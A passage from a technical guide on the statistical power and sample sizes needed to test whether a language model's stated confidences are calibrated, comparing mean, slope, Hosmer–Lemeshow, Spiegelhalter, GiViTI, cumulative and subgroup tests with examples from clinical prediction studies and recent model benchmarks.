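With the mix of confidences in the 100-item example, v is 0.1325. Detecting a gap of 10 percentage points then takes about 105 items, and detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 415, because halving the gap quadruples the number of items needed. With 100 items, the test has a 78% chance of detecting a gap of 10 points but only a 28% chance of detecting a gap of 5. The mean test did not reject calibration in the example, where the observed gap was 5 points. If the true gap were 5 points, the test would fail to reject in nearly three out of four such sets.

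The average p(1 − p), v, also measures how much information each item gives about the calibration intercept. A shift of a in log-odds changes accuracy by about a × v, so the formula becomes n = 7.85/(v a²). With the example's mix of confidences, detecting an intercept of −0.5 takes about 235 items. A shift in log-odds is easiest to detect when confidences are near 50%, because it changes accuracy most there, whereas a gap in percentage points is easiest to detect near 100%, where a calibrated model would make very few errors.

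### Power of the slope test

For the slope, an item's information is p(1 − p)(L − L̄)², where L is the log-odds of its confidence and L̄ the weighted average. Let w be the average of this quantity over the items. The standard error of the slope is about 1/√(nw), so 80% power against a true slope of b takes

n = 7.85 / (w (1 − b)²)

In the example, w = 0.0862, and detecting a slope of 0.5 takes about 365 items. If a model instead used only confidence levels of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, equally often, w would fall to 0.034 and detecting the same slope would take about 925 items.

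| Error to detect with 80% power | Items, mix of the 100-item example | Items, equal shares of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 10 points | 105 | 80 |
| Gap of 5 points | 415 | 310 |
| Slope of 0.5 | 365 | 925 |
| Slope of 0.7 | 1,010 | 2,570 |

When confidences fall in a narrow, high range, the gap is easier to detect but the slope is much harder. With 100 items and the example's mix, the slope test reaches 80% power only when the true slope is about 0.05, where confidence is almost unrelated to correctness. If the true slope is 0.5, its power is 31%. A test with this many items can detect gross overconfidence but will seldom detect that confidences are too extreme.

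The joint test has a higher cutoff than the separate tests of the mean and slope. If only the mean or only the slope is wrong, the joint test needs about 23% more items than the separate test for that error. If both are wrong, the joint test combines the evidence from both errors. It needs about 240 items to detect a gap of 5 points together with a slope of 0.5, which is fewer than the mean test needs to detect that gap or the slope test needs to detect that slope.

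### How rough the formulas are

The formulas use the variance that U would have if the model were calibrated, but the actual variance depends on the true accuracy. With the example's mix, a model that is right 72% of the time instead of 82% has more variable results. Detecting its 10-point overconfidence takes about 115 items, while detecting 10 points of underconfidence takes about 90. For a slope of 0.5 with the average confidence correct, the number of items needed falls from 365 to about 315. On 100 items, the larger variance and whole-number scores together lower the mean test's power against 10 points of overconfidence from 78% to about 73%.

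The formula for the mean test fails when confidences are close to 100%. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers at 90% confidence or more, with a mean of 98.5%. It got 21 of them wrong, whereas a calibrated model would get about two wrong. For a gap that large, the formula gives a sample size of five. But a calibrated model makes at least one error in five such answers 7% of the time, so an exact test needs at least two errors to reject calibration, and reaching 80% power takes 17 items.

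### Models that use a few high values

Stated confidences are often more concentrated than in the 100-item example. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to give their confidence as an integer from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. The three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 on 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those. About 55 answers with a stated confidence of 95 would be enough to detect that 10-point gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Seven such answers have an 81% chance of including at least one error, and a single error refutes a literal 100%.

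Small open models show even less variation. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), six of seven models reported at least 95% confidence on more than 87% of trials, and two never gave a low confidence in over 500 trials. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 13,121 of 15,000 stated confidences were 90 or higher. When a different prompt allowed the model to decline to answer, it did so in 27% of those high-confidence cases, so the high numbers did not reflect all the doubt the model could express.

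The slope is hard to test when the confidences span a narrow range, even if they are moderate. For confidences that vary little, w is roughly their variance divided by p(1 − p). *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to pick out an answer by its author's age. Claude Fable 5 averaged 67.7% confidence with a standard deviation of 7.0 points, and DeepSeek V4 averaged 88.0% with a standard deviation of 5.2. By this approximation, detecting a slope of 0.5 would take about 1,400 items for Claude Fable 5 and 1,200 for DeepSeek V4.

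Models differ in how often their confidence is near the top of the scale. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark on land change in satellite images, recorded confidence of at least 0.9 in 89% of runs for Gemini 3 Flash, 37% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 2% for Claude Opus 5.5. An evaluator should therefore plan the test using confidences from the model being tested, not a figure for language models in general.

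Changing how the model reports its confidence can produce more distinct values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that the open model Qwen3-32B gave only eight distinct confidence values when classifying film reviews, and that more than half its confidences were exactly 95%. They replaced each digit of the stated number with an average over all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. This produced 630 distinct values on the film reviews and up to 2,227 on their other data sets. But the values may be no more spread out than before. If every 95 becomes a number between 93 and 96, the slope is still about as hard to estimate.

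Dai and Wang tested different confidence scales. Every model's confidence separated right from wrong answers better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, relative to how well the model did the task. But when they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the ratings stayed clustered near the top. They did not measure the spread of the ratings in log-odds, so it is unclear whether the shorter scale would reduce the number of items a slope test needs.

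### Clinical evidence on precision

Medical researchers usually choose the size of a validation study to achieve a target confidence interval width rather than a target power. Both width and power depend on the information per item, w. With n items, a 95% interval for the calibration slope is about 3.92/√(nw) wide, so halving its width takes four times as many items.

*External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) simulated validation studies of a formula for diagnosing deep-vein thrombosis, which about 22% of patients had. The simulations assumed the formula was perfectly calibrated. With 461 patients, about 100 of whom had thrombosis, the 95% interval for the calibration slope had an average width of 0.46. With 922 patients, the average width was 0.33. Narrowing the interval to a width of 0.2, roughly from 0.9 to 1.1, required 2,430 patients.

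Language model confidences usually contain less information than these risks. The log-odds of the risks had a standard deviation of 1.47, compared with 0.86 for the confidences in the 100-item example and 0.64 for a set divided equally among confidences of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The table applies the same formulas to all three sets. For the risks, the information per patient comes from the simulated interval widths.

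| Predictions | Slope information per item, w | Items for an interval 0.46 wide | Items to detect a slope of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombosis risks | 0.16 | 461 | 200 |
| Mix of the 100-item example | 0.086 | 840 | 365 |
| Equal shares of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 | 0.034 | 2,140 | 925 |

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, calculate that 949 patients are needed to estimate the calibration slope of a formula that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, if the confidence interval is to be 0.3 wide. They also drew 100 calibration curves for a perfectly calibrated formula, each from 100 simulated patients. At a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk on these curves ranged from about 60% to 100%.

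Pavlou, Qu and colleagues derived standard errors for the intercept and slope from the same two quantities, v and w, in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (2021). They checked them against 10,000 simulated data sets per scenario. When the log-odds were normally distributed, the formulas that averaged over the whole distribution matched the simulations to within 3% for the intercept and 4% for the slope, or 8% for the slope when only 50 patients had the outcome. A model with the confidences of the 100-item example would make 50 errors in about 280 answers, so the simulations support using the formulas on sets of about that size, but not on sets of 50 or 100.

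### Why counting errors is not enough

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more, where an event is a patient who has the outcome. For a language model that is usually right, wrong answers are the rarer outcome, so a model with 95% accuracy would need about 2,000 questions to make 100 errors. Pavlou and colleagues trace an earlier recommendation, of at least 100 events and 100 non-events, to a calculation for 80% power at the 5% level.

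The width of the slope interval depends on how widely the predictions are spread as well as on the number of errors. With 100 errors, the interval is 0.46 wide for the thrombosis formula, about 0.57 for the mix in the 100-item example and about 0.73 for equal shares of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. In simulations by Snell and colleagues, the interval was more than 1 wide even with about 500 events when the log-odds had a standard deviation of only 0.2. If half the patients have the outcome, 500 events means 1,000 patients. Each contributes about 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01 to the information, so the formula gives an interval about 1.2 wide.

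The rule also leaves out correct answers. Snell and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of events, intervals were narrower when the outcome was rare, because the study then included more patients in total. An evaluator who follows the rule can therefore collect too few items or far too many.

### Planning by simulation

Snell and colleagues propose replacing the rule with a simulation of the planned study. They specify the distribution of the log-odds and the true intercept and slope, simulate many data sets of a given size, and increase the size until the average interval is narrow enough. To plan a test instead, an evaluator can count rejections:

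1. Collect the model's confidences on a few dozen pilot questions. They do not need marks.
2. Choose the smallest error worth detecting, as an intercept a and a slope b.
3. Draw n confidences from the pilot with replacement, and convert each to log-odds L.
4. Mark each simulated answer right with the probability whose log-odds are a + bL.
5. Run the planned test exactly as on real data, including any clipping of 100% and any null simulation.
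6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at least 1,000 times. The share of rejections is the power.
7. Change n until the power reaches 80%.

Estimating power by simulation avoids the normal approximation and accounts for whole-number scores. With 1,000 repetitions and a true power of 80%, the estimated power has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The same approach works for other tests. For example, *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) used simulation to find the power of a calibration test for several answer options with 400 to 5,000 items.

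Riley and colleagues say the distribution of confidences is the hardest input to specify, and suggest a pilot study when no earlier data exist. Medical researchers have to recruit patients for a pilot, but testing a language model only requires paying to run the questions, and the pilot items can count towards the final test set.

Assuming a true slope of 1 is prudent when planning for precision. Snell and colleagues found that an interval 0.2 wide required 2,430 patients if the true slope was 1, 2,141 if it was 0.9, and 1,900 if it was 0.8. A slope below 1 moves the true probabilities closer to 50%, where each outcome is more informative.

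When the number of questions is fixed, as with an existing private benchmark, the evaluator can instead report the smallest calibration error that the set could have detected with 80% power. A result of "p = 0.17" is more informative if the report adds that the test had 80% power only against gaps of about 10 points or more.

### A benchmark of 200 questions

For the 200 questions of ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues publish each model's accuracy, Brier score and ECE, but not its confidence on each question. The Brier score is enough for a rough power calculation because a calibrated model's expected Brier score is v, the average of p(1 − p). If v is about 0.103, the Brier score of Claude Opus 4.6, then 200 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.4 percentage points and a 60% chance of detecting a gap of 5. For the nine models with Brier scores up to 0.149,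 the gap that can be detected with an 80% chance is between 6.4 and 7.6 points. Overconfidence at high confidence raises the Brier score above v, so these gaps are somewhat overestimated for overconfident models.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a published ECE of 0.069, and the gap between its mean confidence and accuracy can't be larger than that. Its underconfidence is therefore close to the limit of what 200 questions can detect. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's miscalibration is much easier to detect. Its Brier score was 0.367, while a calibrated model's expected score can't exceed 0.25, the value at 50% confidence. Even with the largest possible variance, detecting a 30-point gap would take only about 22 questions.

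Results for a single category are much less precise because each category has only 50 questions. On unknowable questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, models' confidence is usually 25%. At that confidence, 50 questions give 80% power to detect a gap between confidence and accuracy only if the gap is at least about 17 points.

The unknowable questions do help with the slope, because they put many answers at confidence levels far from the rest. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 25% confidence and 150 at 92%. Its mean confidence would be 75%, close to the published accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 (76%). If it were calibrated, its expected Brier score would be 0.102, also close to that model's published score. The slope information per item would be 0.32, almost four times that of the 100-item example, and about 100 items would be enough to detect a slope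 of 0.5.

But the slope then mainly compares guesses with confident answers. If the model were right on 45% of its answers at 25% confidence and 92% of those at 92%, the fitted slope would be 0.75. That would usually be taken to mean that its confidences are too extreme, although its only error is underconfidence when it guesses. Such a set also provides very little evidence about whether accuracy differs as much as it should between answers at 85% and answers at 95%.

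### Choosing questions of varied difficulty

Adding easier and harder questions gives more information about the slope only if the model's confidence changes with difficulty, and often it barely does. In *EarthRecord*, Gemini 3 Flash answered 92% of computed questions and 66% of mapping questions correctly, but its mean confidence fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for an open model trained with rewards for calibrated confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics benchmarks, while its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. In such cases, harder questions add little to the slope test, but the mean test can easily detect overconfidence on them.

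A more direct method is to select questions by the model's own confidence. A calibrated model should still look calibrated, because calibration holds at each level of confidence separately. An evaluator with many unmarked questions can collect the confidences first, then pay experts to mark a sample that covers the range. If half the marked answers had 60% confidence and half had 95%, detecting a slope of 0.5 would take about 245 marked answers, compared with 365 for the mix of confidences in the example. This saves money only when marking is the main expense. Selecting questions this way also changes the average gap, so the evaluator has to reweight it to describe the original questions. A sample split between 60% and 95% also leaves the middle of the curve untested.

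Selecting questions by whether the model answered them correctly makes the calibration test invalid. Even a calibrated model will look overconfident on questions it previously got wrong, because it tends to get them wrong again.

Evaluators should also fix the mix of subjects and difficulty levels in advance. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found that letting the mix vary between test sets drawn from a mathematics benchmark made the standard deviation of accuracy almost three times the baseline, and that fixing the mix removed this increase.

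### Adding sources instead of questions

Many benchmarks draw several questions from the same template, text or code repository, and these are less informative than the same number of unrelated questions. Qiu measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template generates many variants with different names and numbers. The standard deviation of accuracy was 2.7 percentage points across test sets of 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only 10 templates.

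The correlation between problems from the same template was 0.74. If the residuals were as strongly correlated, using 10 variants per template would multiply the number of items needed by 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, under the correction for repeated answers described earlier. Detecting a 10-point gap would then take about 800 problems from 80 templates, instead of 105 problems from 105 templates. With only 10 templates, even an unlimited number of variants would provide no more information than about 14 independent problems (10/0.74).

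Drawing test items from only a few sources loses less information when the items within each source are more varied. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the correlation within a repository was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Qiu's figures are for accuracy, but a calibration test depends on the correlation between residuals (each mark minus the reported confidence). This correlation is lower if the model reports less confidence on the templates it gets wrong more often. If the model reports 95% for everything, the correlation is the same as for accuracy, because the same number is subtracted from every mark.

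An evaluator can estimate the correlation from earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, the public results of 10 earlier systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical new system to within 3% when tasks came from at least two repositories. Without earlier results, Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources, because smaller pilots were much less reliable. The pilot and the final test set should not share sources. On GSM-Symbolic, the 15-question pilot took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for one full evaluation, so a pilot is worthwhile only if the evaluator reuses the estimate.

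## Errors the intercept and slope cannot see, and tests that can

A miscalibrated model can pass the joint test of intercept and slope because the test set is too small or because the model's errors have a shape that two parameters can't describe. More items help only in the first case. Other tests can detect errors of the second kind, but they usually have less power to detect simple overconfidence.

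### Tests as weighted sums

The mean test adds up the residuals, each item's mark minus its confidence. The slope test multiplies each residual by the log-odds of its confidence, measured from the weighted average L̄, before adding. In 1986 the statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed a test that multiplies each residual by 1 − 2p instead. All three tests have the same form, with a different weight w for each item:

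z = Σ w(y − p) / √( Σ w² p(1 − p) )

The table gives the weights and results for the 100-item example.

| Confidence | Residuals, summed | Weight, mean test | Weight, slope test | Weight, Spiegelhalter's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 | −0.90 | −0.2 |
| 0.80 | −2 | 1 | 0.08 | −0.6 |
| 0.90 | −5 | 1 | 0.89 | −0.8 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1.64 | −0.9 |
| Weighted sum | | −5 | −3.87 | 4.1 |
| Standard deviation under calibration | | 3.64 | 2.94 | 2.10 |
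| z | | −1.37 | −1.32 | 1.95 |
| p-value | | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Spiegelhalter's weights come from the Brier score. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) describes his test as a standardised form of that score. For a mark y of 0 or 1,

(y − p)² = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(y − p)

The first term depends only on the stated confidence, and its average is the Brier score expected under calibration. The second term averages zero if the model is calibrated. In the example, the Brier score is 0.1735 and the score expected under calibration is 0.1325. The difference, 0.041, is the weighted sum of 4.1 divided by 100. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) points out that researchers who equate the Brier score with calibration overlook the first term.

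The p-value is 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold for rejection. The weighted sum changes in steps of 0.1 here, and the test would have rejected calibration at 4.2. Spiegelhalter's test comes closer to rejection than the mean and slope tests because it combines the errors that they measure separately. For confidences like these, 1 − 2p is almost proportional to the log-odds, so the test behaves much like a test of slope 1 with the intercept held at 0. Using the log-odds as weights, without subtracting L̄, gives z = −1.86.

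A model whose log-odds are all twice what they should be (a = 0, b = 0.5) is overconfident at every level in the example, most of all at 0.90 and 0.95. On 100 items with this mix, Spiegelhalter's z would average 4.1 in absolute value, compared with 3.4 for the mean test and 2.7 for the slope test. But Spiegelhalter's test needs about 25% more items than the mean test to detect a constant shift in log-odds.

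### How errors cancel

A test based on a weighted sum of errors misses any pattern of errors whose weighted sum is zero. Spiegelhalter's weights change sign at 50% confidence, so overconfidence below 50% can cancel overconfidence above it. Suppose a model gives half its answers at 25% confidence and half at 75%, and is right 15% and 65% of the time. It is overconfident by ten points at both levels, but its expected Brier score is 0.1875, the same as if it were calibrated, so Spiegelhalter's test can't detect the error. The mean test would detect it easily. A set such as ConfidenceBench is prone to this kind of cancellation because it has many answers at 25%.

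Some patterns of error cancel under all three sets of weights. With the mix of confidences in the example, a model that was right on 57%, 87%, 81% and 100% of its answers at 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 would have a true calibration error of 0.06, but all three weighted sums would average almost exactly zero, however many items the evaluator collected. This pattern is unusual because accuracy drops from 87% to 81% as confidence rises from 0.80 to 0.90, but models that mostly report a few round numbers could plausibly be badly calibrated at one of them.

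### Squaring the gaps: the Hosmer–Lemeshow test

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test avoids cancellation between groups of items by squaring each group's gap before adding:

H = Σ (o_g − e_g)² / (n_g p_g (1 − p_g))

Here o_g is the number of right answers in group g, e_g is the number expected under calibration, n_g is the number of items, and p_g is their mean confidence. The usual ten groups make little sense for a model that uses four confidence values, so the example uses one group per value.

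| Confidence | Right | Expected right | Expected wrong | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 13 | 12 | 8 | 0.21 |
| 0.80 | 22 | 24 | 6 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 22 | 27 | 3 | 9.26 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Sum | 77 | 82 | 18 | 11.35 |

H is 11.35, which has a p-value of 0.023 on four degrees of freedom, so this test rejects calibration, whereas the joint test, with a p-value of 0.16, did not. Most of H comes from the 0.90 group, which had 22 right answers where calibration predicts 27. H splits exactly into the joint score statistic, 3.62, and a remainder of 7.73, which measures departures that an intercept and slope cannot describe. The remainder has a p-value of 0.02 on two degrees of freedom.

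The chi-square distribution is an approximation that requires enough expected successes and failures in every group, as *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms* explains. The example has only three expected errors at 0.90 and one at 0.95. Four errors among the 20 answers at 0.95 would alone contribute 9.47 to the statistic, just short of the 5% cutoff of 9.49, so almost any deviation in the other groups would make the test reject calibration. The effect here is small, since the test falsely rejects about 5.5% of calibrated models with these confidences instead of the intended 5%, and the exact p-value for the observed data is 0.028. More than a quarter of the false rejections come from sets with at least four errors at 0.95. The approximation gets worse with fewer items or higher confidences, and it is then safer to calculate the p-value by null simulation.

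Like ECE, the test is also sensitive to how the answers are grouped. If the answers at 0.90 and 0.95 are grouped together, H falls to about 5.4 on three degrees of freedom and the p-value rises to 0.14.

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test can detect many kinds of error, but it has less power against simple ones. With the example's mix of confidences, the mean test needs about 235 items to detect an intercept of −0.5 with 80% power. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test needs about 360 with four groups and 485 with ten, because each extra degree of freedom raises the cutoff without adding any evidence of a shift. But it would reach 80% power with about 270 items against the pattern that cancels under all three weighted sums. Van Calster and colleagues advise against using the test routinely, citing earlier simulations in which it performed poorly.

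### Why the test must come before the marks

Depending on the test, an evaluator could report the 100-item example as "calibration not rejected, p = 0.16", "borderline, p = 0.05" or "miscalibrated, p = 0.02". The evaluator can't pick among these results afterwards, because a test keeps its stated false-alarm rate only if it was chosen in advance.

A calibrated model would also produce a dip or a bump somewhere in many test sets, so the dip at 0.90 does not by itself justify choosing a test that treats each confidence value separately. If the evaluator had planned to run the joint test, Spiegelhalter's test and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, multiplying the smallest exact p-value by three to correct for multiple testing would give 0.084, which is no longer small enough to reject calibration. This overcorrects slightly because the tests overlap.

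The choice of test should depend on which error matters. The mean test or the joint test is most useful for detecting general overconfidence. If the model uses only a few confidence values and someone will act on one of them, such as by accepting every answer given at 90%, a separate test at that value is the most direct check. For example, a calibrated model would make eight or more errors in 30 answers at 90% confidence only 0.8% of the time.

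### The GiViTI belt

The GiViTI test, named after an Italian network for research on intensive care, lets the calibration curve bend. It extends the regression of the intercept and slope to a polynomial in the log-odds L:

logit P(right) = α₀ + α₁L + α₂L² + … + α_m L^m

A calibrated model has α₁ = 1 and every other coefficient equal to zero. For confidences that come from outside the test data, Ebrahim and El-Kotory's procedure starts from the straight line, m = 1. It adds the squared term if that raises twice the log-likelihood by more than 3.84, then tries the cubed term in the same way, and stops at the first term that fails. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the final curve and perfect calibration. Its reference distribution isn't a plain chi-square, because it has to account for the marks also being used to choose m.

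The procedure also draws a belt around the curve, containing all the polynomials of that degree that fit the data nearly as well. Wherever the belt excludes the diagonal, the evaluator can say that the model is over- or underconfident at those confidences, which makes the result easier to use than a single p-value.

In the example, the squared term improves the fit by only 2.6, so the procedure stops at the straight line and gives the same result as the joint likelihood-ratio test, a p-value of 0.22. A cubed term would have improved the fit by a further 4.1, enough to pass the threshold, but the procedure stops before trying it. Low-degree polynomials have difficulty fitting a dip at one confidence value followed by a recovery. This caution means the test loses little power when the errors are a shift or a stretch, because it adds an unnecessary squared term only about 5% of the time.

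### Running totals

A cumulative test sorts the items by confidence and tracks a running total of the residuals, so it needs no bins or fitted curve. The total fluctuates around zero if the model is calibrated, but falls steadily across any range of confidences where the model is overconfident.

*Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* defines two statistics from this running total. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the total's largest distance from zero. The Kuiper statistic is the difference between the total's highest and lowest points, including the starting point of zero, and equals the largest total error over any unbroken range of confidences. The evaluator divides either statistic by √(Σ p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of the final total under calibration. With many items, a calibrated model's running total behaves like Brownian motion, the standard mathematical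 description of a random path, so known formulas give the p-values. Under these conditions, the scaled Kuiper statistic averages about 1.60.

In the example, the running total after each of the four confidence levels is 1, −1, −6 and −5. The largest distance from zero is 6, or 1.65 after scaling, and the range is 7, or 1.92 after scaling. The Brownian formulas give p-values of about 0.20 for the largest distance and 0.22 for the range. Both p-values are somewhat too high because the formulas assume that the evaluator checks the path continuously rather than at four points.

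The paper recommends cumulative statistics partly because they have no settings that an evaluator could adjust to get a preferred result. That holds when every confidence is different, but language models often repeat the same few values, and the order of tied items then affects the path of the running total. The paper puts ties in random order. In the example, if all eight wrong answers at 0.90 came before the right ones, the running total would drop to −8.2 and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value would fall from 0.20 to just under 0.05. Such an order is very unlikely, but an evaluator can eliminate the effect of tie order by reading the total only at the end of each confidence level and computing the p-value by simulation under the null hypothesis.

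These tests lose little power. To detect a constant shift in log-odds, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version needs only about 6% more items than the mean test, because a steady drift shows up in the running total almost as clearly as in the final sum. It can also detect errors that cancel overall. *Testing for calibration in binary classification settings*, from the documentation of the open-source Python library MAPIE, demonstrates this with 2,000 simulated items whose log-odds run evenly from −5 to 5. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.3 or 0.7 leaves average confidence equal to the average true probability, so the mean test cannot detect the error, but the cumulative test rejects both versions decisively. The library also computes Kuiper and Spiegelhalter p-values. Running totals are less effective at detecting errors that change sign quickly, as in the example where the surplus at 0.95 is next to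 the shortfall at 0.90.

### T-Cal and smoothed curves

Wide bins detect broad calibration errors and narrow bins detect local ones, so T-Cal, the test by Lee and colleagues, uses several widths at once, and the evaluator doesn't have to guess the right one. It computes the debiased squared calibration error at each width and compares it with the distribution expected from a calibrated model. It rejects calibration if the error is too high at any width. The drawback is that every width needs a stricter cutoff to keep the overall false-alarm rate at its stated level.

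Lee and colleagues proved that T-Cal is close to the best possible test when the calibration curve is smooth, and that no test can reliably detect miscalibration if the curve is merely continuous. Their theory also assumes that confidences vary continuously, which is true of token probabilities but not of stated percentages. For models that give only a limited set of values, they suggest classical tests. In the example, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected calibration, while the debiased error on the same four bins was well below its 5% cutoff. The results differed because Hosmer–Lemeshow divides each squared gap by its variance, so a shortfall counts for more at 0.90, where errors should be rare.

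Loess, a smoothing method, also estimates the curve without bins. It estimates the share of right answers at each confidence from nearby items, weighting the nearest most heavily. Van Calster and colleagues tested it on simulated patients for whom the true curve was the diagonal. They drew 50 test sets at each of several sizes from 100 to 1,000 patients, half of whom had the outcome. The smoothed curves strayed from the diagonal and varied more than the calibration slope did.

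Even the slope was imprecise on 100 patients. A formula developed on 10,000 patients had a slope of 0.75 (standard error 0.27) when tested on 100 new patients, and 1.00 when tested on 10,000. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 200 events and 200 non-events for a flexible curve, twice as many as for the intercept and slope. With the confidences in the 100-item example, a calibrated model would have to answer about 1,100 questions to make 200 errors. A smoothed curve from 100 items will almost always show wiggles, and the evaluator cannot tell from the plot which are real.

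### The July 2026 benchmark

Ebrahim and El-Kotory ran the largest recent comparison of these tests. They compared more than twenty tests at sample sizes from 200 to 5,000, with 10,000 simulated data sets per scenario. To measure false alarms, they fitted logistic regressions of the correct form under five distributions of the predictors. To measure power, they left out either a squared term or an interaction between two predictors, and tried each omission at a slight and a pronounced level.

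Several older tests raised false alarms in nearly every data set under the most difficult distributions. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test kept its false alarm rate at the stated level but had mediocre power. Spiegelhalter's test almost never rejected a model, whether or not the model was correct, and the joint test of intercept and slope, which the paper calls the unreliability index, had essentially no power. The paper recommends five core tests, including GiViTI, and advises against relying on Spiegelhalter's test or the joint test.

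That advice does not apply to a language model's confidences, because the benchmark tested each regression on the data used to fit it. Fitting a logistic regression by maximum likelihood makes the residuals sum to zero, both unweighted and weighted by the fitted log-odds. The calibration intercept is therefore 0 and the slope 1, and the joint statistic is zero for every data set, however wrong the model. Ebrahim and El-Kotory attribute the lack of power to the test's blindness to curved errors, but their own description of GiViTI gives the fuller explanation. When a model is tested on the data used to fit it, GiViTI starts from the squared term because the straight line is then exact.

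The same constraint leaves Spiegelhalter's test with almost no power on a fitted model. The test's weights, 1 − 2p, are so close to a straight-line function of the log-odds that fitting removes nearly all the variation in the weighted sum of residuals. For a fitted model with the confidences of the 100-item example, less than 1% of the variance would remain. The test would still divide by the full standard deviation, so z would almost never come near 1.96. A language model's confidences are fixed before anyone marks the answers, so nothing forces the residuals to cancel, and both tests keep their power.

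The tests that did best in the benchmark won't necessarily work as well here either. McCullagh's test was the strongest overall, detecting the pronounced interaction more than 70% of the time with only 200 observations. It standardises the sum of (y − p)²/(p(1 − p)), with corrections for fitting. Without any fitting, the statistic reduces to another weighted sum of residuals, with weights (1 − 2p)/(p(1 − p)). Errors can therefore cancel, as they can in the other weighted sums, and probabilities near 0 or 1 get enormous weight. In the 100-item example, the test gives z = 1.29 and a p-value of 0.20.

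Ebrahim and El-Kotory also applied the tests to a regression that left out two known interactions and was fitted to 188 births, 58 of them with low birth weight. Almost none of the tests detected the omission, with p-values of 0.26 for Hosmer–Lemeshow, 0.59 for GiViTI and 0.87 for Spiegelhalter. Ebrahim and El-Kotory argue that a loess curve revealed it, because the curve waved around the diagonal and moved closer to it once they added the interactions. But 58 events is far below the 200 that Van Calster and colleagues recommend for such a curve, and a larger model fitted to the same births would usually bring the curve closer anyway. The wave may have been real, but this comparison is weak evidence that evaluators should trust smoothed curves on small sets.

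### Errors hidden at a single confidence

All of these tests use only the confidence and the mark, so they can't detect a failure of strong calibration, in which overconfidence on some kinds of question cancels underconfidence on others at the same stated confidence. Dey and colleagues give an extreme example. A model reports 80% confidence for every answer and is right 80% of the time, and all its wrong answers come from confusing minutes with hours. Its ECE is zero with unlimited data, and every test described so far passes it as often as it would pass a calibrated model.

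To find such an error, the evaluator needs another feature of the item, such as its subject, length or source. The simplest method is to name the subgroups in advance and run the mean test in each. Very few items are needed to detect an error this extreme. With ten subgroups and a 5% significance level split equally among them, four wrong answers out of four at 80% confidence in one subgroup are enough to reject calibration, because a calibrated model would produce them only 0.16% of the time.

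Milder errors are much harder to find. In a subgroup of 20 answers at 80% confidence, the mean test reaches 80% power only when the gap is about 25 points or more. If the evaluator tests five such subgroups and splits the 5% significance level among them, the gap must be about 31 points. Van Calster and colleagues call comparisons within subgroups insightful, but warn that further subdivision soon leaves too few patients in each subgroup for a reliable result.

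Lane describes the grouping diagram, a plot for the same purpose. It splits the items in each confidence bin into two groups, using the items' features to make the difference in accuracy as large as possible. Because the marks determine the split, the two groups will differ somewhat in accuracy even for a model without hidden errors. The plot can therefore suggest a subgroup, but testing that subgroup requires different items.

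### Testing many subgroups at once

In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) combine many subgroups in one number by dividing each subgroup's Kuiper statistic by its standard deviation under calibration and taking the largest result. Small subgroups produce large raw values by chance, so without the division the "worst" subgroup would usually be one of the smallest. For a calibrated model that reports 80% throughout, the average Kuiper value, as a share of the items, can be as high as 0.14 in a subgroup of 20 but only 0.06 in the full set of 100. In their experiments, unscaled results were mostly noise.

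Their software can also create subgroups automatically, by repeatedly choosing a feature at random and splitting the items at its median until about ten are left. With 100 items, this allows only about three splits. Null simulation turns the largest scaled value from a measure into a test. The simulation also corrects for the number of subgroups, as long as the evaluator takes the maximum over the same subgroups in every artificial set.

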